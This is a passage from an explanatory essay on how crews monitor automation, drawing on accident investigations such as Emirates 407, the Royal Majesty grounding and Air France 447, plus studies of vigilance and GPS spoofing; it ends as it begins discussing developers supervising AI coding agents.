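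Engineers could add another check, such as a second computer that estimates the weight from the wing's angle to the air and the current speed. It would probably detect a discrepancy sooner than a pilot would. But engineers would have to think of this comparison in advance, whereas the two pilots with a booklet could make several useful comparisons that nobody had planned.

### Emirates flight 407

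On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people aboard began its take-off from Melbourne with speeds and engine thrust suited to an aircraft about 100 tonnes lighter. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, reconstructs the crew's preparation from cockpit recordings, documents and interviews. The two operating pilots had two relief pilots with them for the long flight to Dubai, so the cockpit was not short of people.

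The crew calculated its take-off figures on a laptop, which had replaced paper charts and had no data connection to the aircraft. The aircraft's flight computer showed a weight of 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add one tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9, most likely by hitting the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it. The laptop then gave 145 knots instead of 161 as the speed for raising the nose, and a thrust setting that was far too low.

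The airline's procedures contained five checks that could have exposed the wrong weight. First, the captain was supposed to check the laptop entries silently. He began, but there was other activity in the cockpit and he did not see the error. The two pilots were then supposed to compare the weights in the laptop and the flight computer aloud. They skipped this comparison, probably because of the distractions and the first officer being busy with the departure clearance. A later check of the same two weights was normally silent, and the investigators could not tell whether the pilots did it.

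For the fourth check, the first officer read both weights aloud. He correctly read 361.9 from the flight computer. The flight plan, where he had copied the laptop's result, showed 262.9. He read this out as "326.9" and immediately changed it to 362.9. He thought he had made a slip in copying, so he altered the written 2 to a 3, which removed the evidence of the discrepancy he had found.

The last check used the "green dot speed", at which the aircraft flies most efficiently with its flaps and wheels up. This speed depends mainly on weight, so comparing the laptop's value with the flight computer's indirectly compares the weights entered in each. The two values should have been within two knots of each other. The captain had read the laptop's 225 aloud about a minute before the first officer read 265 from the flight computer. The captain hesitated and said "yes". The investigators suggest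 that he was looking for a difference in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers.

The pilots did complete another comparison correctly. The captain read out the speeds he had typed into the flight computer, and the first officer checked them against the flight plan. The two sets matched because both came from the laptop, so this check could reveal a copying error but not a wrong weight.

A person made the original mistake and people missed it at every check designed to catch it, so having more people in a cockpit does not guarantee that someone will notice an error. The ATSB also cites a 2004 observational study by Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson, in which airline crews detected fewer than half of their errors and defences such as checklists caught only 0.8 per cent. Seifert and Hutchins reported a much better record for navigation teams, although the studies may have counted errors differently.

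The arrangement of the information probably made it harder. An MD-80 speed card stays next to the weight display, but the A340's flight plan had no set place for the green dot speed. The captain said he normally wrote it on a separate piece of paper, and he may not have had it to hand when he needed it. The pilots also could not rely on a sense of what was normal. In the previous two months, the four of them had flown several types of Airbus at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, with take-off speeds that varied by more than 50 knots. They told investigators the figures had become "just numbers".

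Two incidental checks might also have worked. The first officer thought that one of the laptop's results "looked high" and intended to look into it, but other tasks distracted him. One of the relief pilots, a captain, habitually checked the take-off calculation, sometimes by repeating it on the second laptop. He didn't check it that night because the first officer was using one laptop and the people crowded into the cockpit blocked the way to the other.

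During take-off, the first officer raised the nose as planned, but the aircraft was too slow to fly and its tail struck the runway. The captain felt that "something was not right" and selected full thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, became airborne just beyond it, and hit a light and several antennae before climbing away and later landing safely at Melbourne. The captain's reaction very likely prevented a worse accident, but it came late. No instrument compared the aircraft's acceleration with what it needed, and the take-off had felt to all four pilots like an ordinary one in a heavy A340.

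The aircraft's own computer had the right weight throughout, much as the ship's bridge had the missing compass correction. It accepted take-off speeds that did not fit that weight because it had no function for comparing them. In a similar earlier failure, at Auckland in 2003, a Boeing 747's computer calculated the take-off speeds itself, but the captain replaced them with speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The two sets differed by about 20 knots, and the computer gave no warning.

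Emirates responded by having two pilots calculate the figures separately on their own laptops, and by adding a space for the green dot speed to the flight plan. A second calculation should catch a typing slip, though it won't help if both pilots start from the same wrong weight.

Airbus added the missing comparison to its software, which checks the take-off speeds that pilots enter against limits calculated from the aircraft's weight. In a simulation with flight 407's figures, it displayed a warning. Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024) describes further checks that the aircraft is on the intended runway and has enough runway ahead. On the A380 and A350, another function measures the aircraft's performance during the take-off roll and warns the crew to stop if it is too poor, a judgment that flight 407's pilots had to make by feel. Airbus announced the speed check in July 2009, four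 months after the accident. By then, according to the ATSB, serious events involving wrong take-off figures had happened at least once a year for two decades.

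## What happened on the bridge when satellite navigation replaced plotting by hand?

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver replaces the whole fix cycle. It continuously calculates the ship's latitude and longitude, and an electronic chart shows the ship as a symbol moving along its planned track. Nobody needs to see a lighthouse to find the ship's position.

Some of the old geometry survives inside the receiver, which times radio signals from satellites whose positions it can calculate. Each travel time gives a distance, but the receiver's clock is slightly wrong, so every distance is off by the same amount:

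measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error).

That leaves four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs four satellites. With a fifth it can test whether the distances agree, much as a third line of position tests the other two. Many receivers do this and reject a satellite that doesn't fit. But the officer normally sees only the resulting coordinates, with no triangle to show how well the measurements agreed. The test also covers only the satellite signals, so it can't catch position errors that come from elsewhere.

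### A cable comes loose

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) go through the same events from the officers' side and ask why each decision made sense at the time.

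The cruise line had moved the GPS antenna four months earlier because the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the signals. The antenna cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where crew sometimes walked. About an hour after departure, the cable pulled out of its connector. Nobody established why, though Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that a sailor taking down the flags may have tripped over it. The receiver lost the satellite signals at 12:52, recovered them briefly, and lost them for good just before 13:12.

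The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. This was a sensible way to fill gaps in GPS coverage when the manufacturer designed the receiver in the 1980s, before GPS was fully operational. But the estimate didn't account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, a rate of only half a knot, which turned its track by less than two degrees over a voyage of some 600 miles.

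The receiver gave a one-second warning chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, probably while the crew was busy leaving port or dropping off the harbour pilot. From then on its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the missing satellite solution, in letters about a sixth the size of the coordinates. The screen was at the chart table behind a curtain, away from the console where the officer on watch sat. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had left it unused.

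The autopilot, made by another company, steered by the position the receiver sent. The receiver marked its dead-reckoned data as invalid but still labelled them as GPS. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or a frozen position, so they had not programmed the autopilot to check the validity mark. The industry's data standard did not specify how such a receiver should indicate dead reckoning. The NTSB still faulted the autopilot's maker, which had claimed compatibility with a standard that included the mark.

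As a further safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check worked only while the receiver had satellite signals. Without them, both devices calculated position from the same speed and compass heading, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted away from both estimates. This common-cause failure prevented the alarm that the officers relied on most from sounding.

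### Thirty-three hours

The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, although by the logged times about 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of signal and the grounding. The captain required a fix on the paper chart every hour, and the officers plotted positions throughout. Plotting by hand had once combined separate observations, but these officers made each fix by copying the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The fixes therefore matched the map on the radar screen, which used the same coordinates.

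A second receiver near the first showed the right position, using Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was probably around 15 miles off its track by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing them. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that it takes real mental effort to judge the distance between two sets of coordinates without plotting them. That would better explain missing a small discrepancy than a large one. At that latitude, 15 miles of westward drift changes the longitude by about 20 minutes of arc, so the displays would have differed by something like 69°00′ against 69°20′.

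The crew had also learned to rely on the wrong warning sign. Before the antenna was moved, short losses of signal made the radar map jump about, which the officers called "chopping", and usually set off the position alarm, so they learned to distrust GPS when the map jumped. Moving the antenna largely cured the problem, and on this voyage the map stayed steady. Lützhöft and Dekker think the officers had come to assume that a stable map was a good map.

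### The last evening

At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo about seven miles off the port bow, at the time and place he expected to see BA, the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo coincided with the buoy's symbol on the radar map, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye. The NTSB thinks it was probably AR, a different buoy that marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. Wind and sea had pushed the ship off course by roughly the same distance and in roughly the same direction, so AR would have appeared where he expected BA. The chief officer had checked the map against a real object, and by bad luck they matched. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer reported passing it but did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

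The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Officers normally do this near land to see nearby dangers in more detail, but the shorter range also kept Nantucket off the screen. About half an hour later, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not generally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Soon afterwards the master came up, looked at the chart and the map, and left without anyone telling him about the lights.

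At 20:42 a fishing boat tried to radio a "cruise boat" and gave its position. The fishermen meant to tell the ship that large cruise ships didn't usually go there, but they didn't say so in English and spoke mostly in Portuguese. Even the NTSB, which was generally critical of the second officer, thought it reasonable that he hadn't responded. The position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, so the call seemed to be for somebody else.

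He never saw the next buoy, BB. When the master telephoned to ask about it, he said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master returned at about 22:00, asked again and got the same answer. A few minutes after he left, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it.

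At about 22:20 the ship swerved and leaned over. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran up from his office, turned on the other radar, set to the 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the rudder hard over, but the ship ran aground at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

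The depth sounder might have warned them as much as 40 minutes earlier. Officers normally set its alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. On this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting used in harbour to stop it from sounding constantly.

### What did the bridge know?

In the weakest sense of knowing, the bridge knew where it was all along. The Loran-C receiver had the right position, and the GPS receiver had registered that its own was no longer valid. The failure was also recorded on paper by an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. It went on printing courses of 197 and 000 degrees while the ship steered about 336, and was still doing so after the ship reached Boston. No person or device combined this information with what the lookouts had seen.

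The bridge did badly on the five abilities. It steered very precisely along the wrong line, and all the officers' evidence for their position came from one GPS receiver. The master asked about the BB buoy to get evidence that didn't come from that receiver. The second officer reported that he had seen the buoy, but he had only inferred this from the GPS, so the master received the same information again as an eyewitness report.

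The NTSB called this deliberate misinformation. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to the second officer, reporting the buoy may have meant much the same as reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. They may well be right about his thinking, but the report was still harmful because the master could not know that the officer hadn't seen the buoy.

Lützhöft and Dekker also disagree more broadly with the NTSB about what counts as a "cue". The NTSB lists repeated signs that the ship was off course and what the officers should have done about them. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that were available from data that people could observe, meaning data whose significance they could grasp while doing their job. An officer who goes to the chart table for a latitude and longitude will probably notice only those. They argue that the second officer encountered one missing buoy and some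 unremarkable lights, and that only readers who know about the grounding see a series of warnings. This argument is convincing for the two small letters on the screen, but weaker for the last two hours, when the lookouts had no map to mislead them and kept reporting things that did not belong in the shipping lanes.

The *Royal Majesty* had an officer and one or more sailors on every watch, so the loss of people does not by itself explain the failure. The *Palau*'s plotter could tell that something was wrong because three separate bearings did not meet. The officer on the *Royal Majesty* saw no such mismatch. The NTSB concluded that an autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C, and sounded an alarm when they differed, might have prevented the accident.

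The company had also done little to prepare its officers for a failure of this kind. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. The second officer had trained on board for three weeks, in routine conditions and without an exam, and the company had not bought the classroom and simulator course that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. In its manual, the manufacturer warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed, and suggested automating the overseeing as well.

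### Was the old bridge safer?

Electronic navigation almost certainly did not make shipping more dangerous overall. Insurers counted more than 200 large ships lost worldwide each year in the early 1990s and fewer than 30 in 2024, although the fleet had grown. These totals include fires, storms and sinkings, and ship design, inspections and weather forecasts improved over the same decades, so the totals cannot show how much of the decline came from electronic navigation.

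Accident studies from the time of the *Royal Majesty* also give little reason to prefer the older methods. The NTSB quotes a 1995 paper by Rothblum and colleagues, which cites a study of 100 marine casualties. Equipment that suited its users badly contributed to about a third of them, and inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent. The most common knowledge problem was that people misused the radar or did not use it at all, so trusting bad instruments was not the only way crews got into trouble.

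### When the satellites seem to be there

Unlike a loose cable, which affects one ship, radio interference can affect every ship in an area. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver computes a false position that looks normal. The receiver's internal comparison of satellites may not detect spoofing, because a transmitter can make its false signals agree with one another.

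Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in the position broadcasts that ships send out to avoid collisions. Their data covered more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The broadcasts contain whatever position the ship's own receiver has computed, so the researchers had no separate record of where the ships were. They therefore searched for impossible movement: ships that were on land, moving faster than 60 knots, or more than five kilometres from where their previous motion would have put them. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour were impossible. They then looked for places where unrelated ships showed impossible movement at the same time, since a faulty transmitter affects only one ship.

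They found 31 such zones, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. The strict test flagged 2,663 vessels, well under one per cent of the total, for a median of 40 minutes at a time. Interference was therefore uncommon for the average ship but routine in places such as the Black Sea, where some zones stayed active for days.

Some false positions are easy to spot, as when ships near Gaza appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. The container ship *MSC Antonia* seems to have received a more plausible false position. It ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Schuler (2025) reported in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* that the tracking firm Windward had blamed spoofing within three days of the grounding. Another firm, Pole Star Global, reached a similar conclusion. The ship's broadcast position had shifted onto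 a straight false track before the grounding.

The ship's owner had not publicly confirmed the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The outside analysts could see that the broadcast positions were false, but the broadcasts don't show what the officers were looking at or whether they had other sources of information.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same false track in data from 21 January, nearly four months before the grounding. The bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 nearby ships appeared to shift onto straight lines near Port Sudan, at the same latitude as the *MSC Antonia*'s line to the fifth decimal place. A bridge crew has only its own receiver to go on, but somebody who compares a dozen ships can see that they all show the same error. If the unit of analysis is the whole fleet, the information needed for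 a warning existed months in advance, though apparently nobody was using it for that.

The method would have missed the *Royal Majesty*'s error, because the ship's false positions followed a smooth course at a normal speed and no other ship shared the error. Raymaker and colleagues accept that they cannot detect gradual displacement and treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Keeping a second way to find the ship

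Interference with GPS has renewed interest in older methods. In October 2026 the UK's maritime agency advised the sector to plan for disruption and practise alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). The British government also wants international approval for eLoran as a source for ships' navigation systems, as the campaign group RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports. eLoran is a modern version of Loran-C, the land-based system that showed the correct position on the *Royal Majesty*. The United States shut down its Loran-C stations in 2010, when GPS seemed to have made them unnecessary.

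The US Naval Academy brought celestial navigation back into its training in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon. With the exact time and an almanac, each measurement gives a line of position, and three lines form a triangle again. The method uses no radio signals that an enemy could jam or spoof.

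Under a clear sky, a practised navigator can usually use celestial navigation to fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is useless in a narrow channel but would reveal a 17-mile error on the open sea. The *Royal Majesty*'s log recorded cloud on the day of the grounding. Celestial navigation also needs regular practice, and a crew that never uses it in ordinary work has no occasion to teach it in the course of that work.

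### Ships with nobody aboard

Small uncrewed vessels already do survey work at sea. Larger ones are at an earlier stage. The *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre Norwegian container ship designed to sail without people, entered service in 2022 with a crew. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) describes a serious accident involving one of the small vessels, the *X18*, which was less than five metres long. On 19 September 2025, it was surveying in a wind farm off the English coast when it collided with a 22-metre boat taking technicians to a turbine. The larger boat took in water but got back to port. The *X18* sank, and nobody has recovered it.

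The interim report doesn't give a cause. The investigators considered how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules that apply to uncrewed craft. Because the wreck is still on the seabed, they can learn what the *X18* detected before the collision only from data it sent ashore or from other records.

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous ships. It planned a voluntary version for 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The working groups agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

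This keeps a person responsible, but it leaves open how that person would know to intervene. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have taken the wheel at any time during those 33 hours. The master finally went to the bridge because he felt the ship lean while he sat at his desk. A master ashore would not feel this, and would depend on an engineer having thought to install a sensor for it and connect it to an alarm.

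## What happened in the cockpit when pilots became monitors?

The master of an uncrewed ship would be a monitor, someone who watches automated work and steps in only when something looks wrong. Airline pilots have spent much of their working time in that role since the 1980s, and psychologists have tested how well they do it. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic account of the difficulty is about industrial plants but also uses examples from aircraft.

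### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to do without them. The designer automates every task they can and leaves the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Something is likely to be wrong with the plant at that point, so the operator needs to take unusual actions and have more skill than average. But the automation has removed the routine work that would have given the operator practice.

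Manual control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may start to overshoot again, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, and reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

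The monitor also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing, but a monitor who has to take over within seconds has no time for that.

Watching an automated system is difficult in itself. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, so the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers did much the same when they plotted wrong positions every hour.

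Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 kept the aircraft under control for a while after one engine lost power. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who supervise AI agents. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose without practice or how quickly they lose it.

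### Losing track and losing attention

People are out of the loop when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing and are slow or unable to take over. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested this with 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them in time. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

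The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels divided four jobs between the student and the computer: watching the screen, thinking of options, choosing one, and carrying it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control passed from the automation to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the students what was happening and what would happen next.

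While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. But according to Endsley and Kaber's later paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reducing people's part in carrying out the plans made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. The arrangement that worked best in normal conditions therefore prepared them poorly for a failure. Since the trials lasted only ten minutes, the students had probably lost track of the task rather than lost any skill.

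Research on attention in long watches began in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study it. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move in equal steps around a blank dial and reported each time it jumped twice the usual distance. After half an hour they detected about ten per cent fewer jumps, and their performance kept falling, though more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Bainbridge cited this work when she called it "humanly impossible" to keep watching for unlikely faults.

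Pilots don't usually stare at one dial for two hours, though. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The monitoring pilot has to make a callout as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. These experienced pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter, even with an experimenter sitting behind them. Their performance didn't decline during a watch, but the watches lasted only about 16 minutes on average, and other tasks kept interrupting them.

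The interruptions also reduced callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of them when they were only monitoring, but 42 per cent when they were also talking or operating equipment. Every two minutes or so, the experimenter asked whether their thoughts were on the flight. At the highest level of automation, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41 per cent of the time when they were the monitoring pilot and 21 per cent when they were the pilot flying. Both jobs consisted mostly of watching the automation, so just being the designated monitor seems to have made people feel less involved.

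Calling this kind of monitoring "humanly impossible" seems too strong. During approaches, when air traffic control left gaps between one altitude and the next, pilots mostly let their minds wander, and it seemed to do little harm. But they knew that the callouts were coming, while someone watching for a rare fault doesn't know that one is coming.

### What the pilots could still do by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) report that the same sixteen pilots also flew with parts of the automation switched off. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments. Only two still practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's control movements. None still practised navigating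 without the flight computer.

The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. While descending towards the airport without autopilot or flight director, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with everything off.

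The researchers then replaced the flight computer with the older method of navigating by radio beacons. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots tuned the right beacon and fifteen found their way to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Seven were miles off the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made no significant error. Without the automation, pilots have to keep a picture of the flight in their heads and, as Casner told Inside Science, "build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

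In the last part of the study, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and twelve strayed from their altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, fifteen of the sixteen pilots eventually diagnosed it. But fifteen also let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice before they solved the problem, and the others set it off between 4 and 13 times.

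The results support Bainbridge on thinking skills more than on hand skills. They don't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because the study had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, but they may always have been less attentive. The study also measured pilots individually. The co-pilot worked for the researchers and had instructions not to volunteer help, whereas a real crew might have caught some of these errors. All sixteen pilots had learned the manual skills before they came to rely on automation, so the study can't settle Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

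### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed two years later. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later.

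The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and small control inputs would have kept the aircraft nearly level. But the pilot flying made large inputs and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

The crew's difficulties began with how the aircraft reported the fault. A check designed to recognise blocked probes had detected a sudden fall in several measured speeds, and the flight control computers switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall. The message screen listed consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeed data. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages that did not lead him to the unreliable airspeed procedure, and neither pilot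 called for it.

On an A330, each pilot steers with a sidestick and can't easily see how the other is moving theirs. The second co-pilot noticed the climb on his instruments and told his colleague, who was flying, several times to descend. But he didn't give a target altitude or nose angle, and the correction was too small. He also switched his colleague's display to a different source of airspeed data just before the original source recovered, so the display showed the wrong speed for longer.

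The flight director's bars disappeared and then came back by themselves, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing they would hold the cruising altitude. The bars look the same in either mode, and only a line of text shows which one is active.

Hutchins had worked on this kind of problem in the 1990s. His project page, *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, describes a prototype control panel for automatic flight, designed to make important differences in meaning easy to see.

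The stall warning was even more misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. It stopped because the measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, and the computers treated readings from the stall sensors as invalid below that speed. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

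Training had also left gaps. Both co-pilots had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, where they expected the warning. Their exercise on unreliable airspeed did not include a flood of messages. Crews in earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied had also doubted the stall warning and had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre, but they had kept their aircraft under control. In Casner's simulator, fourteen of the sixteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. The BEA's evidence supports both poor presentation of the fault and insufficient skill as explanations, but we can't determine from one accident how much each contributed.

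The captain returned 52 seconds after the first call for him, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen how the situation developed and had no time to find out. He was like Bainbridge's operator who has to take over without first spending a quarter of an hour in the control room.

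### Accidents became rarer anyway

The overall record suggests that automation has made flying safer, despite accidents like this one. Airbus's accident statistics divide jets into four generations, from the early jets of the 1950s to those with computer-controlled flight, such as the A330. Over their service lives, the first generation had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights, the second had fewer than one, and the fourth has had roughly 0.1.

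Some of that improvement came from more reliable engines, better training in simulators, and new equipment that warned crews of high ground ahead, rather than from automation. Older jets have also tended to end up with poorer airlines. But the most automated aircraft have the best record, which would be hard to explain if turning pilots into monitors had done great harm overall.

Bainbridge could still be right about takeovers. For the accidents that depend on a pilot's response,

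accidents = number of emergencies × share that pilots mishandle.

Automation can make flying safer even if it makes pilots worse at handling emergencies. Suppose, with made-up figures, that crews of an older aircraft face 100 emergencies per million flights and mishandle one in 100, which gives one accident. If automation reduces the emergencies to five, but out-of-practice crews mishandle one in ten, the accident rate halves even though crews are ten times more likely to mishandle an emergency. The remaining accidents will probably look like failures of human skill, even though restoring the old cockpit would cause more accidents.

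### Why the flight engineer could leave

Removing the flight engineer is the closest thing to a large-scale test of taking a person out of this system. The US pilots' union wanted a third crew member on new jets, and the government appointed a task force to settle the dispute. In 1981 the task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the Boeing 757 and 767 and the aircraft later called the MD-80, whose speed bugs Hutchins described. Two-person crews became standard, and the feared loss of safety did not appear in the accident rates.

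Several things probably allowed two pilots to work without a flight engineer. Much of the engineer's job followed rules that designers could build into machines. Manufacturers also replaced much of the engineer's panel with a central display, which on many aircraft showed the crew what had failed and what to do about it. Above all, the two remaining pilots had already been doing most of the cross-checking, and each could still hear the other misread a number.

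This arrangement works best for faults the designers foresaw. Casner's pilots did worse when the researchers disabled the warnings, and flight 447's display had no message for the underlying fault. A flight engineer might have diagnosed it, but on the simulated 747 flight that Hazlehurst described, the engineer blamed the weight computer, which was right. Extra people sometimes help. In 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 and damaged many other systems. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they needed about 50 minutes to work through the messages before landing safely. But in 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco with four pilots in the cockpit, and Casner and Schooler point out that none had noticed the falling airspeed on the display in front of them.

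The engineer's seat had also been a training post. At many US airlines, new pilots started there and watched experienced crews work before they flew as co-pilots, much as Navy novices took bearings before they plotted them. Airlines had to replace this training with simulators and supervised flying. There is no sign in the accident record that the change did serious harm, but accidents would be a poor measure of what new pilots no longer learned by watching.

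### One pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers have since proposed reducing the crew further. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would be aboard, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Airlines could then make some long flights without the extra pilots they now carry to allow for rest. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

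Some of the reasons are physical. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and would sometimes need the toilet. The resting pilot might need several minutes after waking to think clearly. On flight 447 the captain was back in under a minute, and even that was too late to work out what was happening.

The study also identified the loss of cross-checking as a problem. This is where the proposal differs most from the removal of the flight engineer, which left two pilots to check each other. Flight 447's second co-pilot did not save the aircraft, but he noticed the climb when the display showed no message about it.

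EASA has turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which might detect a drowsy pilot or flag a wrong entry. It could help two-pilot crews before anyone relies on it to replace one of the pilots.

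## What do people who supervise AI systems still know about the work?

Pilots have monitored automation for decades, but many software developers began only recently. They supervise coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text) to open files and run commands. The developer describes a change in ordinary English, and the agent plans it, edits the code, runs tests and asks for approval. Most of these steps leave a written record, so Hutchins's method of following representational states from one medium to the next works fairly well for this kind of work.

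### Following one request through an agent

Suppose the developer of an online shop types, "Give a 10 per cent discount on orders over £100." The shop also charges £6 for delivery. The developer means only the price of the goods but doesn't say so.

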